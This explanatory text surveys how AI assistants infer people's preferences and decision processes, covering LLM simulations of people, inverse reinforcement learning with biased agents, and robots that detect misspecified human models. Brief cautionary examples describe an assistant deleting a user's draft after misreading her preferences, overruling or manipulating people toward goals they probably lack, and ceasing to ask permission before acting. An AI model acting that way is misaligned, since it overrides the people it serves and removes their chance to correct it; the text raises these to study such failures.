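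With GPT-5.4, the agents matched people's choices 71% of the time on average when GPT had written their prompts, and 74% when Claude had.

### Models trained on people's choices

One remedy is to train a language model on what people actually do. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that did this with the same collection of gambles and predicted people's choices about as well as simpler programs designed for the purpose. Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the idea in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) to Psych-101, a broad collection of psychology experiments, and presented the result as a foundation model of human cognition.

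*S1CogBench* (2026) helps to show why special training might be needed. In one task, random guessing would give each human choice a probability of 25%. The open model that performed best on its own typically gave people's actual choices a probability of only 21%. Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur, had the best result at 26%, just above chance. In another task, players could uncover parts of a tree of rewards before choosing a path. A Qwen model earned nearly as much as a player who uncovered everything, but typically gave people's choices a probability of 9%, compared with 20% for a uniform guess. These comparisons depend on the task and on how the researchers turned each model's output into a choice, but they show that a model can become better at a task without becoming better at predicting people who do it.

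Critics of Centaur mostly accept that it can predict behaviour, but dispute whether this makes it a model of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism, and that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who compare only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that reaches the same answers in another way.

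*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports an odd result that supports the critics. A language model was trained only on calculations, with no examples of human decisions. Its internal representations could still predict how people choose between gambles and between rewards at different times, especially when numbers appeared in its training data as often as they do in real life.

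Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether language models follow a proposed process of human choice. According to the theory, people shopping for a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price, so they are more likely to buy a premium product. Across 140,000 product choices, all 12 language models chose the premium product more often when the situation suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. But when the researchers varied price and quality separately in ten of the models, only 26% of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes in attention. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the figure would have been 25%. The researchers compared the models with the theory, not with new data from people, so their conclusion depends on the theory being right.

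The same gap appears when researchers ask about people's reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's reasons for their opinions of a product, such as one person's doubt that plant-based ingredients could give adequate protection, to predict whether they would buy it. Real people's reasons produced the best predictions, while reasons that a language model had invented for simulated people often made the predictions worse.

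How much this matters depends on what the assistant uses the model for. In De Peuter and Kaski's formula, the assistant needs to predict how a person will respond to advice, and a model that fits people's choices could do that well without explaining their responses. But the assistant also has to infer what the person wants, and a good fit to their choices may not reveal that. In the earlier choice between one unit now and an item tomorrow, even perfect predictions wouldn't show the assistant which option to recommend.

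### Practising on simulated users

Training and testing assistants with real users is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. Like the Overcooked programs that learned to cooperate by playing with copies of themselves, these assistants may learn to work with partners that don't behave like people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which language models trained to follow instructions simulated people poorly because they were too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

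*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators on the full set of 165 tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test that normally uses a simulated customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, which would have given a developer who relied on it another reason to think the assistant was ready.

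*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing which language model played the customer could change an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse than they were on hard ones. One possible explanation is that real people help an assistant through hard tasks in ways that simulated customers don't, as Carroll and colleagues' players seemed to do when they worked around their partner's habits.

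The problem also occurs outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some common kinds of behaviour and produced others that real users didn't show. As one remedy, the paper explores combining two simulators with different weaknesses, much as Zhang and colleagues trained their cooking program with a variety of partners.

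All three comparisons show that simulated users give a misleading picture of how an assistant will perform, but they don't show that people were worse off because a developer relied on a simulator. Showing that would require training otherwise identical assistants with different simulators and then giving them to real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* claims to be the first systematic study of this kind.

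Any harm may affect some customers more than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant could therefore pass tests with simulated customers and still fail these speakers more often than its developer expects.

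## Learning the decision process from behaviour

Designers who are unsure how people decide can have the assistant consider several possibilities and infer from a person's behaviour which one fits. De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip assistant did this on a small scale by estimating whether each traveller avoided distant places. This approach can correct serious errors, but it still needs assumptions, because behaviour alone doesn't show which of a person's habits are mistakes.

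### Donuts on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method for inferring what someone wants together with what she believes and how she weighs the future. The test cases are walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one, a woman takes the shortest route towards the café, comes to a donut shop near the end and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. An assistant that assumes she plans well has to attribute this walk to random error.

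Evans and colleagues explain it as temptation. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1 / (1 + k·d), where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 4 to her and lunch at the café is worth 6. At the start, the donut shop on her route is four steps away and the café six, so the donut counts for 4/5 = 0.80 and the lunch for 6/7 = 0.86, and she sets off for the café. When the donut shop is one step away and the café three, the donut counts for 4/2 = 2 and the lunch for 6/4 = 1.5, so she stops for a donut.

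With these made-up distances, she would behave this way only if lunch was worth between 5.6 and 8. If it was worth less, she wouldn't have set off for the café, and if it was worth more, she would have walked past the donuts. So an assistant that allows for temptation can learn quite a lot from a walk that would otherwise look like noise.

In Evans and colleagues' terms, the woman on this walk is "Naive" because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A "Sophisticated" walker with the same tastes expects to give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

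The assistant doesn't know in advance what kind of person it is watching. Each of its hypotheses specifies how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether and how steeply she discounts, whether she foresees her own lapses, and how random her choices are. It calculates the probability of the observed walk under every combination on a grid of these values, then applies Bayes' rule. If it isn't told that she knows the town, it also considers that she may not have realised the nearer donut shop was open, or that she took the long route hoping to eat at the noodle shop and found it shut.

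In one case, the assistant sees an agent take three walks. Two end at a donut shop and one at the café, after a detour that avoids temptation. The assistant assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café. An assistant whose model leaves out temptation concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of the same walks, telling them that the walker usually liked the café. The highest-rated explanations were that she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing her tastes. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three, with temptation behind false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The model ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the walk only if her values fall in a narrow range, like the 5.6 to 8 above.

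For the three walks, 54% of 50 people thought she preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues give a 7-point margin of error, but a 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result is still good evidence that people don't simply assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often.

Agreement with people's judgement is weaker evidence that the model is right. The walker is imaginary, so nobody can check what she wanted, and Liu and colleagues found that people tend to judge one another to be more rational than they are. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than people's judgement is a priority.

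The method also chooses only among the explanations its designers supply. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. If an assistant allows for hyperbolic discounting but not for bad estimates, it might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

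### Estimating how quickly someone forgets

*More Than Irrational* applies the same idea to memory, and its method works while the user is still doing her task. The user moves through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and she earns a reward for reaching whichever end of the T shows the same object. The reward is larger if she gets there quickly. At every step, she forgets each sighting of the object with a fixed probability θ. She otherwise plans as well as she can, taking her forgetfulness into account.

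Under this rule, a user with perfect memory (θ = 0) looks once and goes to the right place. At θ = 0.4, she stays to look several times, which helps because a single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting only 22% of the time. If she looks on five steps in a row, she has a 42% chance of still remembering at least one sighting after the latest has been through three rounds. At θ = 0.7, she sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking is useless, so she guesses.

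The assistant estimates θ as follows:

1. Before the user starts, the designers compute the best policy for each of eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1.
2. For each value, the assistant keeps a collection of guesses about what the user remembers.
3. After each step, it applies that value's rate of forgetting to every guess, and works out what the user would then believe about the object.
4. It multiplies each guess's weight by the probability that a user with those beliefs would have done what she just did.
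5. It adds up the weights for each value of θ and rescales the totals to get the probability of that value.

Computer scientists call this a nested particle filter. It avoids listing every possible sequence of memories, a number that soon becomes unmanageable.

In tests on simulated users, most of the improvement in the estimate of θ came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three attempts at the maze. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and after 100 the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true value. In one run where θ was 0.4, the assistant at first rated 0.6 about as plausible as 0.4, because users with these two values often act alike.

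In a second experiment, the assistant used these estimates to choose how to help. It could do nothing, remind the user of what she had seen, or tell her where to go. Reminding her carried a small penalty, and telling her where to go carried a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders, often just before they had to choose a direction. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly told users where to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder almost at once.

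All these users were simulated using the assistant's own model of memory. The assistant also knew how the maze worked and what the users wanted, so it had to infer only how fast they forgot. The results therefore show that it can quickly correct a wrong parameter, but not that it would notice a wrong model structure. A real user might go back to the room because she doubts her eyesight, not her memory. The assistant would probably classify her as forgetful and keep reminding her of something she already remembers.

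### Separating low value from impatience

The assistant learned whether θ was 0.4 or 0.6 by watching for longer, but more of the same behaviour doesn't always help. In the example of one unit now or an item tomorrow, an assistant that treats the discount as unknown can learn only that R multiplied by the discount is 0.75. It can distinguish between the possible values of R and the discount by observing choices where both rewards arrive tomorrow.

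| Value of the item (R) | Discount on tomorrow | Picks the item over a unit now | Picks the item over a unit tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 38% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1 (none) | 38% | 38% |

About a dozen choices in which both rewards come tomorrow would give odds of 20 to 1 for the true explanation (top row) over the one that misled the assistant before (bottom row), with the odds averaged on a logarithmic scale.

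These figures depend on the assistant knowing that β is 2. If it doesn't, a range of values for β, the discount and R fit the two kinds of choice. For instance, a β of 3, a discount of 0.5 and an R of 1.67 fit the agent's behaviour as well as the true values do. Every combination that fits makes the item worth more than the unit, so the assistant will still rank them correctly. It could find all three numbers by also offering both rewards today, when the agent would pick the item 98% of the time.

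An assistant that can choose what to offer therefore has an advantage over one that only watches. But this works because the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with a simple discount. If the agent follows some other rule, the three kinds of choice will still produce three numbers, but the assistant may misinterpret them.

### When the same impatience could be a bias or a preference

Even if the assistant works out that R is 3 and the discount is 0.25, it can't tell whether the impatience is a bias or a preference. The agent would make the same choices in either case, whatever the assistant offered.

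Whether the impatience is a bias or a preference matters if the assistant sets a default that the agent never changes. Waiting for the item gains 2 units if the impatience is a bias and loses 0.25 if it is a preference. To maximise expected value, the assistant should make "tomorrow" the default whenever it thinks there is more than an 11% chance of a bias. It could therefore be 85% sure that the agent is impatient by preference and still overrule that preference, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more extreme form of this danger, in which an assistant manipulates people to satisfy a goal they probably don't have.

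Inconsistent behaviour gives the assistant a little more evidence. The woman who set out for the café and ended up with a donut seems to have disagreed with herself. But someone still has to decide whether she was right when she set out or when she reached the donut shop. Evans and colleagues decide this in their formula, which treats her undiscounted values as her preferences and the discounting as part of how she plans. If they had modelled her as liking whatever is closest, their model could have predicted the same walks without concluding that she preferred the café.

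Other biases raise the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says this bias, called anchoring, is formally very close to a taste. In both cases, something about the situation raises the price a person will pay. We call the number's effect a bias and the flavour's effect a taste because we think flavour is a better reason to pay more, and that judgement doesn't come from watching people buy chocolate.

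### Three ways to explain everything Alice does

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is a general problem. They use the word "planner" for a decision process that turns a reward function into a policy. Even if an assistant knew a person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, it couldn't work out her planner and reward function from it, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy.

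Alice, who put off her paper until the last possible day, shows how this works. Each row below explains everything she does.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: always does what is best | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to wait and then write the paper in a rush |
| Anti-rational: always does what is worst | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hated waiting, hated writing, and did both for that reason |
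| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything |

All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, although the first two are absurdly tailored to it. An assistant that believed the first would encourage her to go on exactly as she was. One that believed the second would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do, including finishing the paper. One that believed the third would have no reason to help at all.

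If every reward function remains possible, even a cautious course of action is not safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether this preference would help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

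Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward that explain her behaviour also reproduce it once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward, so together they can't be much shorter than a million characters. Each of the three explanations in the table is that shortest program plus a short addition, such as "do this whatever the reward", so all three are close to the shortest explanation possible.

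Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone who pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal but acts, in the same way, as if it were reversed. The two explanations are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one in the decision process.

In a less artificial example from the same paper, a poker player matches her opponent's bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. In practice, an observer could try to tell which by watching her play when she knows his cards, but would still be relying on assumptions about how people think.

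Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. They give some informal arguments for this, but no proof. The true explanation has to specify which of Alice's habits are mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's judgments differ between occasions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour, and haven't found one.

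The conjecture could be wrong. If Alice's behaviour comes from a set of goals and a fallible way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces it might contain those two parts. The explanations in the table would then be slightly longer than the true one. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But switching to a different programming language could easily add or remove 20 bits, so it would be risky to infer what Alice wants from such a small difference in length.

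Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also counts the program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the explanations in the table, but not ones that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational one in others.

They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that it can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

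### Learning a planner from thousands of tasks

Shah and colleagues tested how much an assistant could learn with a few such assumptions. They had the assistant train a neural network to act as the planner, rather than work from a list of biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. It can represent many kinds of bias, including ones the researchers haven't thought of.

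They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that the assistant can learn about her from all of them together. This isn't enough by itself, because she could still be anti-rational in every task. So they added one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- **The assistant knows what she wants in some tasks.** It trains the network on those tasks until it reproduces her behaviour. Then it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the network's behaviour matches hers.
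- **She is close to rational.** The assistant first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour, so the search starts near rationality and may not move far from it.

The tests used twelve simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically with or without foresight, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would work. Each of these six agents also had a version that made random errors. The assistant saw 8,000 grids for each agent, and the first method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. If a perfect planner used the rewards the assistant inferred, it would earn some share of the maximum possible reward. The scores below are that share, averaged across agents.

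| How the assistant models the agent | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adapts | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
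| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning methods did better than either fixed assumption. But on agents without random errors, they did no better than a network that assumed perfect planning, even though five of those six agents had a bias. Much of their advantage came from working well both on agents that made random errors and on agents that didn't. Learning a bias helped most clearly with agents that discounted hyperbolically and also made random errors. For these, the network trained on known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

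Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learning methods scored 87% to 89%. This loss is real, but "dwarfed" seems too strong, since the gain over the Boltzmann assumption was nearly as large as the loss. The exact calculation did very badly when agents made random errors, though a version that allowed for such errors might have beaten everything else in the table.

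Another version adjusted the network and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. It predicted what the agents would do in new grids better than any other method. For the agent that planned perfectly, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% when the network started near rationality. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so a designer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the worst of these assistants. The assistant had found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced the behaviour, and the reward was useless without that planner. This is an experimental example of the problem described by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

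### Which assumptions do the work

Starting near rationality raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%, far more than any amount of flexibility in the network did. This assumption steers the assistant away from absurd explanations like the ones for Alice. But it also makes the assistant more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to her tastes than to her mistakes, which is wrong for someone with a strong, consistent bias.

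Designers can correct that if they can find out the true rewards. An experimenter can tell people what to aim for, as Reddy and colleagues did when they inferred players' false beliefs about physics. But nobody could set one person 7,000 tasks, and she may not plan her life the way she plays a game. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

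Assumptions about the form of someone's mistakes can also greatly affect what an assistant can learn about her preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The assistant can then do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. But they prove that it can't reliably learn how much she values each option. For example, if she ends up watching almost only thrillers, the assistant can't reliably tell whether she likes them slightly more than comedies or vastly more.

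If they assume instead that she becomes Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the assistant can learn the differences in value from what it counts as her mistakes, as in Chan and colleagues' example. If β is 1 and she settles into watching thrillers 73% of the time and comedies the rest, the assistant concludes that a thriller is worth one unit more to her. That number comes from the assumption that she picks comedies by mistake. If she picks them because she likes variety, it is a poor measure of how much more she values thrillers.

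An assistant could use findings from psychology to choose which types of bias to model, and a person's own behaviour to estimate how strongly she has each one. Evans and colleagues included hyperbolic discounting in their model because researchers had already studied it in people. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias often helped even when the assistant was wrong about its strength. Shah and colleagues also recommend an approach between using a fixed list of biases and learning everything from data.

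An assistant might even learn the difference between biases and preferences by reading about it. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the assistant can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The assistant would then treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour, and could predict the paper's contents without taking them as evidence of what anyone wants. He thinks greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the categories themselves would be unclear.

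What people say they want has the same weakness, since an assistant needs some idea of when to believe them. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the agent usually takes one unit now but, when asked, approves of waiting for the item, its impatience may affect its actions more than its preferences. The comparison is useful only if the agent's biases change more than its preferences between acting and judging. That seems plausible for impatience, but less so for someone who approves of whatever sounds respectable. An assistant that trusted her approval would give her a respectable life she doesn't want.

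## Detecting a poor fit and relying less on the model

An assistant can't tell from behaviour alone which of a person's habits are mistakes, so it should expect its model of how the person decides to be wrong somewhere. It can watch for signs that the model fits badly, and it can choose ways of helping that do less damage if it never notices an error.

### Walking around a coffee spill

In the Boltzmann-rational rule, β normally describes the agent, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses it to describe the model. In the paper, a small quadcopter has to cross a room while someone is walking there. The robot assumes she is taking the shortest route to a goal it knows about. If she strays from that route, the robot concludes that its model is missing something, such as a coffee spill on the floor, rather than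 that she is irrational, and lowers its estimate of β.

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule every time she moves. Suppose her goal is five metres to the east and each step takes her one metre east, west, north or south. The model values each step at minus the total distance she would walk to the goal, including that step, which is −5 for a step east, −6.1 for north or south, and −7 for west. The model gives a step north a probability of about 2 in 100,000 if β is 10, and 25% if β is 0.05. A single step north therefore favours the low value by about 15,000 to 1, while a step east favours the high value by less than 4 to 1, so the robot loses confidence in the model much faster than it gains it. The robot also gives older steps less weight, so it can regain confidence once she is past the spill.

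With a high β, the robot predicts a narrow path, and with a low β it predicts that she could go almost anywhere. It rejects any route on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. Checking each moment separately understates the risk over the whole route, but the robot replans continually as she moves.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying among them. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 10 or at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three methods did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill the robot didn't know about, the robot that estimated β kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the three robots kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β arrived several seconds sooner.

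Surprisingly, the robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that estimated β. This may be because a very vague prediction gives every spot a low probability, including the spot right in front of the person. If so, always keeping confidence in the model low does not remove the need to detect when it fails.

The people in these tests were recorded, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter. When its predictions were uncertain, the quadcopter could also easily keep its distance, which an assistant can't do if it is supposed to help someone.

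### A push the robot can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to a robot arm that learns from being pushed. The arm carries a cup of coffee to a table. Suppose its model covers preferences about the cup's height but not its angle. Someone pushes the arm to straighten the cup, and the push happens to lower the cup a little. If the robot assumes that its model can explain every push, it will learn that she wants the cup lower.

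Bobu and colleagues' robot first asks how efficient the push was:

1. It works out the path she seems to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push.
2. It measures how much this changes each feature it knows about, such as the cup's height.
3. It finds the weakest push that would have made the same change.
4. It estimates β from the difference between that push and hers.
5. It converts β into a probability that she was trying to change a feature it knows about.
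6. It adjusts its estimate of what she wants, by less if that probability is low, and plans a new path.

For an arm with seven joints, the formula in the fourth step is

estimated β = 7 / (2λ × (strength of her push² − strength of the weakest push²)),

where λ is how much the robot assumes she dislikes effort. Take λ as 1. If she pushes straight down with a strength of 5, and 4.9 would have been enough, the estimate is 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways with a strength of 5, and a downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup as much, the estimate is 0.15. The robot then has good reason to think she wasn't trying to lower the cup.

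The fifth step needs data. To collect it, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct particular features, so they knew what each push was for, and recorded the resulting values of β. A designer who doesn't know what people are trying to correct couldn't calibrate the robot this way.

Another twelve people tried the robot on four tasks. The robot's model included the feature they were correcting in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. The researchers showed everyone the path to teach, so there was a right answer. When the model lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than holding it fixed (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference.

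People also reported less unintended learning, including less need to undo the effects of their own corrections. But they didn't find the robot significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that learns nothing from a push to straighten the cup avoids learning something false but still hasn't learned to keep the cup straight.

### Two ways to read a low β

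A low estimate of β could mean that the person is careless or that the model is missing something. Either way, the assistant should learn less from her behaviour, but the two explanations have opposite implications for whether it should ask her before acting.

The assistant in the earlier example is 80% sure its draft email is right. By the off-switch formula, asking before sending gains it 0.15 if the user's β is 3 and loses it 0.07 if her β is 1. Suppose she keeps rejecting good-looking drafts because they go to a client she no longer works with, which the assistant doesn't know. Its estimate of β falls from 3 to 1. If it attributes the fall to poor judgment on her part, it will stop asking and start sending, although her rejections were right. If it attributes the fall to an error in its model, it will also become less confident in its drafts, and at 60% confidence it gains 0.13 by asking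 even if β is 1.

An assistant therefore needs separate estimates of how reliable the agent is and how well its model of her fits, which are hard to get from behaviour alone. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't even distinguish a missing goal from a mistake in the Boltzmann-rational rule.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task, whereas a robot using Milli and colleagues' check for missing features would keep obeying. A sensible compromise would be to do what the person asks this time without concluding anything about what she wants in general.

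### Wrong models that fit well

A method that looks for behaviour no goal can explain will miss cases where the wrong goal fits the behaviour well. Bobu and colleagues found this when they tested a version that learns from complete demonstrations. It considers every combination of a goal and a value of β, and reports a poor fit if the most likely β is low for every goal. Twelve people guided the robot's arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the person. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that no goal explained what they did. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, and the robot became confident from such a path that the person cared about the laptop.

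The other people's paths went close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all twelve together. Varied data can expose a false explanation this way. But a robot that considers more goals also needs more varied data, because one of the goals is more likely to fit by accident.

Estimating β doesn't help in the example of one unit now or an item tomorrow. An assistant that ignores discounting can match the agent's choices with any β above zero by setting the item's value to 1 − 0.5/β. It could conclude that β is 100 and the item is worth 0.995, and see no sign of a poor fit. The same problem remains if half the choices are between rewards that both arrive tomorrow. The assistant treats the two kinds of choice as identical, so for any β it can still find an item value that matches the overall figure of 55%.

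The assistant could find this error by checking its predictions for each kind of choice separately, because the 55% is an average of 38% for one kind and 73% for the other.

A designer can fit the model to some of the agent's behaviour and test it on the rest. If the assistant learns only from choices between now and tomorrow, and she tests it on more of the same, it will pass even though its model is wrong. She needs to hold back a whole kind of situation, such as choices where both rewards arrive tomorrow. In twenty of those choices, this assistant would expect the agent to pick the item about eight times, but the agent would pick it about fifteen times.

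An assistant that learns as it goes can test its model continually by predicting each action from the earlier ones and adding up −ln(the probability it gave to what the agent did). *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes this as forward validation. The total is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the total for predictions based only on how often the agent picks each option in each kind of situation, with no theory of its goals. If half the choices are of each kind, this baseline would beat the assistant that ignores discounting by odds of 20 to 1 after about 46 choices on average, not counting those needed to learn the frequencies.

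Failing such a test is good evidence that the model is wrong, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the inferred goal is right. Among Shah and colleagues' learning methods, the one that best predicted behaviour in new grids inferred useless rewards.

### Learning more slowly

If an assistant can't tell whether its model is wrong, it could at least take longer to become certain. Tempered updating does this by raising the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

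new probability of a hypothesis ∝ old probability × (probability of the data under the hypothesis)^η.

This is Bayes' rule when η is 1. If η is 0, the assistant never learns anything, and for values in between, it gives each observation less than full weight.

In the now-or-tomorrow example, the odds for the wrong value of the item (0.75) over the right one (3) grow as follows, averaged on a logarithmic scale:

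| η | After 5 choices | After 10 choices | After 50 choices | Best-fitting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 million to 1 | 10⁴⁰ to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 40 to 1 | 1,600 to 1 | 10¹⁶ to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.75 |

Tempering slows the assistant down, but it still becomes certain of the same wrong conclusion. With η at 0.1, it needs fifty choices to become as confident in that conclusion as it would otherwise be after five.

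The delay may still be useful. In the example where the assistant can swap the item for a single unit, an assistant that began with the two values equally likely stopped asking for permission after seeing the agent take one immediate unit. With η at 0.4, it would still ask after seeing the agent do this twice in a row, and stop after the third time. The agent refuses the swap 73% of the time, so asking would probably prevent the mistake. But the delay lasts for only two more observations before the assistant starts to override the agent, and if the assistant's model had been right, asking during the delay would have been unnecessary.

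Grünwald and van Ommen designed their method for a different problem, which is that a learner with a wrong model may not even reach the closest hypothesis. Theorems guarantee that it will, but only under conditions that can fail in quite ordinary problems. In one of their experiments, half the data points lay exactly at zero and the rest were scattered around a flat line. The statistician's model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere, but it did include the flat line. Standard Bayesian updating should have settled on that line, but it favoured more and more complicated curves as data accumulated, and predicted badly.

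Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by a modified form of forward validation. For each candidate value, it predicts every observation from the earlier ones. It then averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses instead of taking the log loss of their average prediction. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give the next action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, but their individual losses average 1.20. If both had given it 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 by either method. SafeBayes therefore penalises a value of η that leaves the learner divided between hypotheses that disagree.

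With 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen say that it will choose a value far below 1 only if standard updating leaves the probability spread over conflicting hypotheses. That wouldn't happen in the now-or-tomorrow example, where standard updating settles quickly on 0.75 and predicts the agent's choices perfectly. SafeBayes probably wouldn't slow the updating there, so the designer would have to choose a low η herself. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that more research is needed to show whether the failure occurs with real data.

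### Planning for the worst case

An assistant can also choose actions that give an acceptable result under every model in some set. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in a slightly different one, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving another kind of car.

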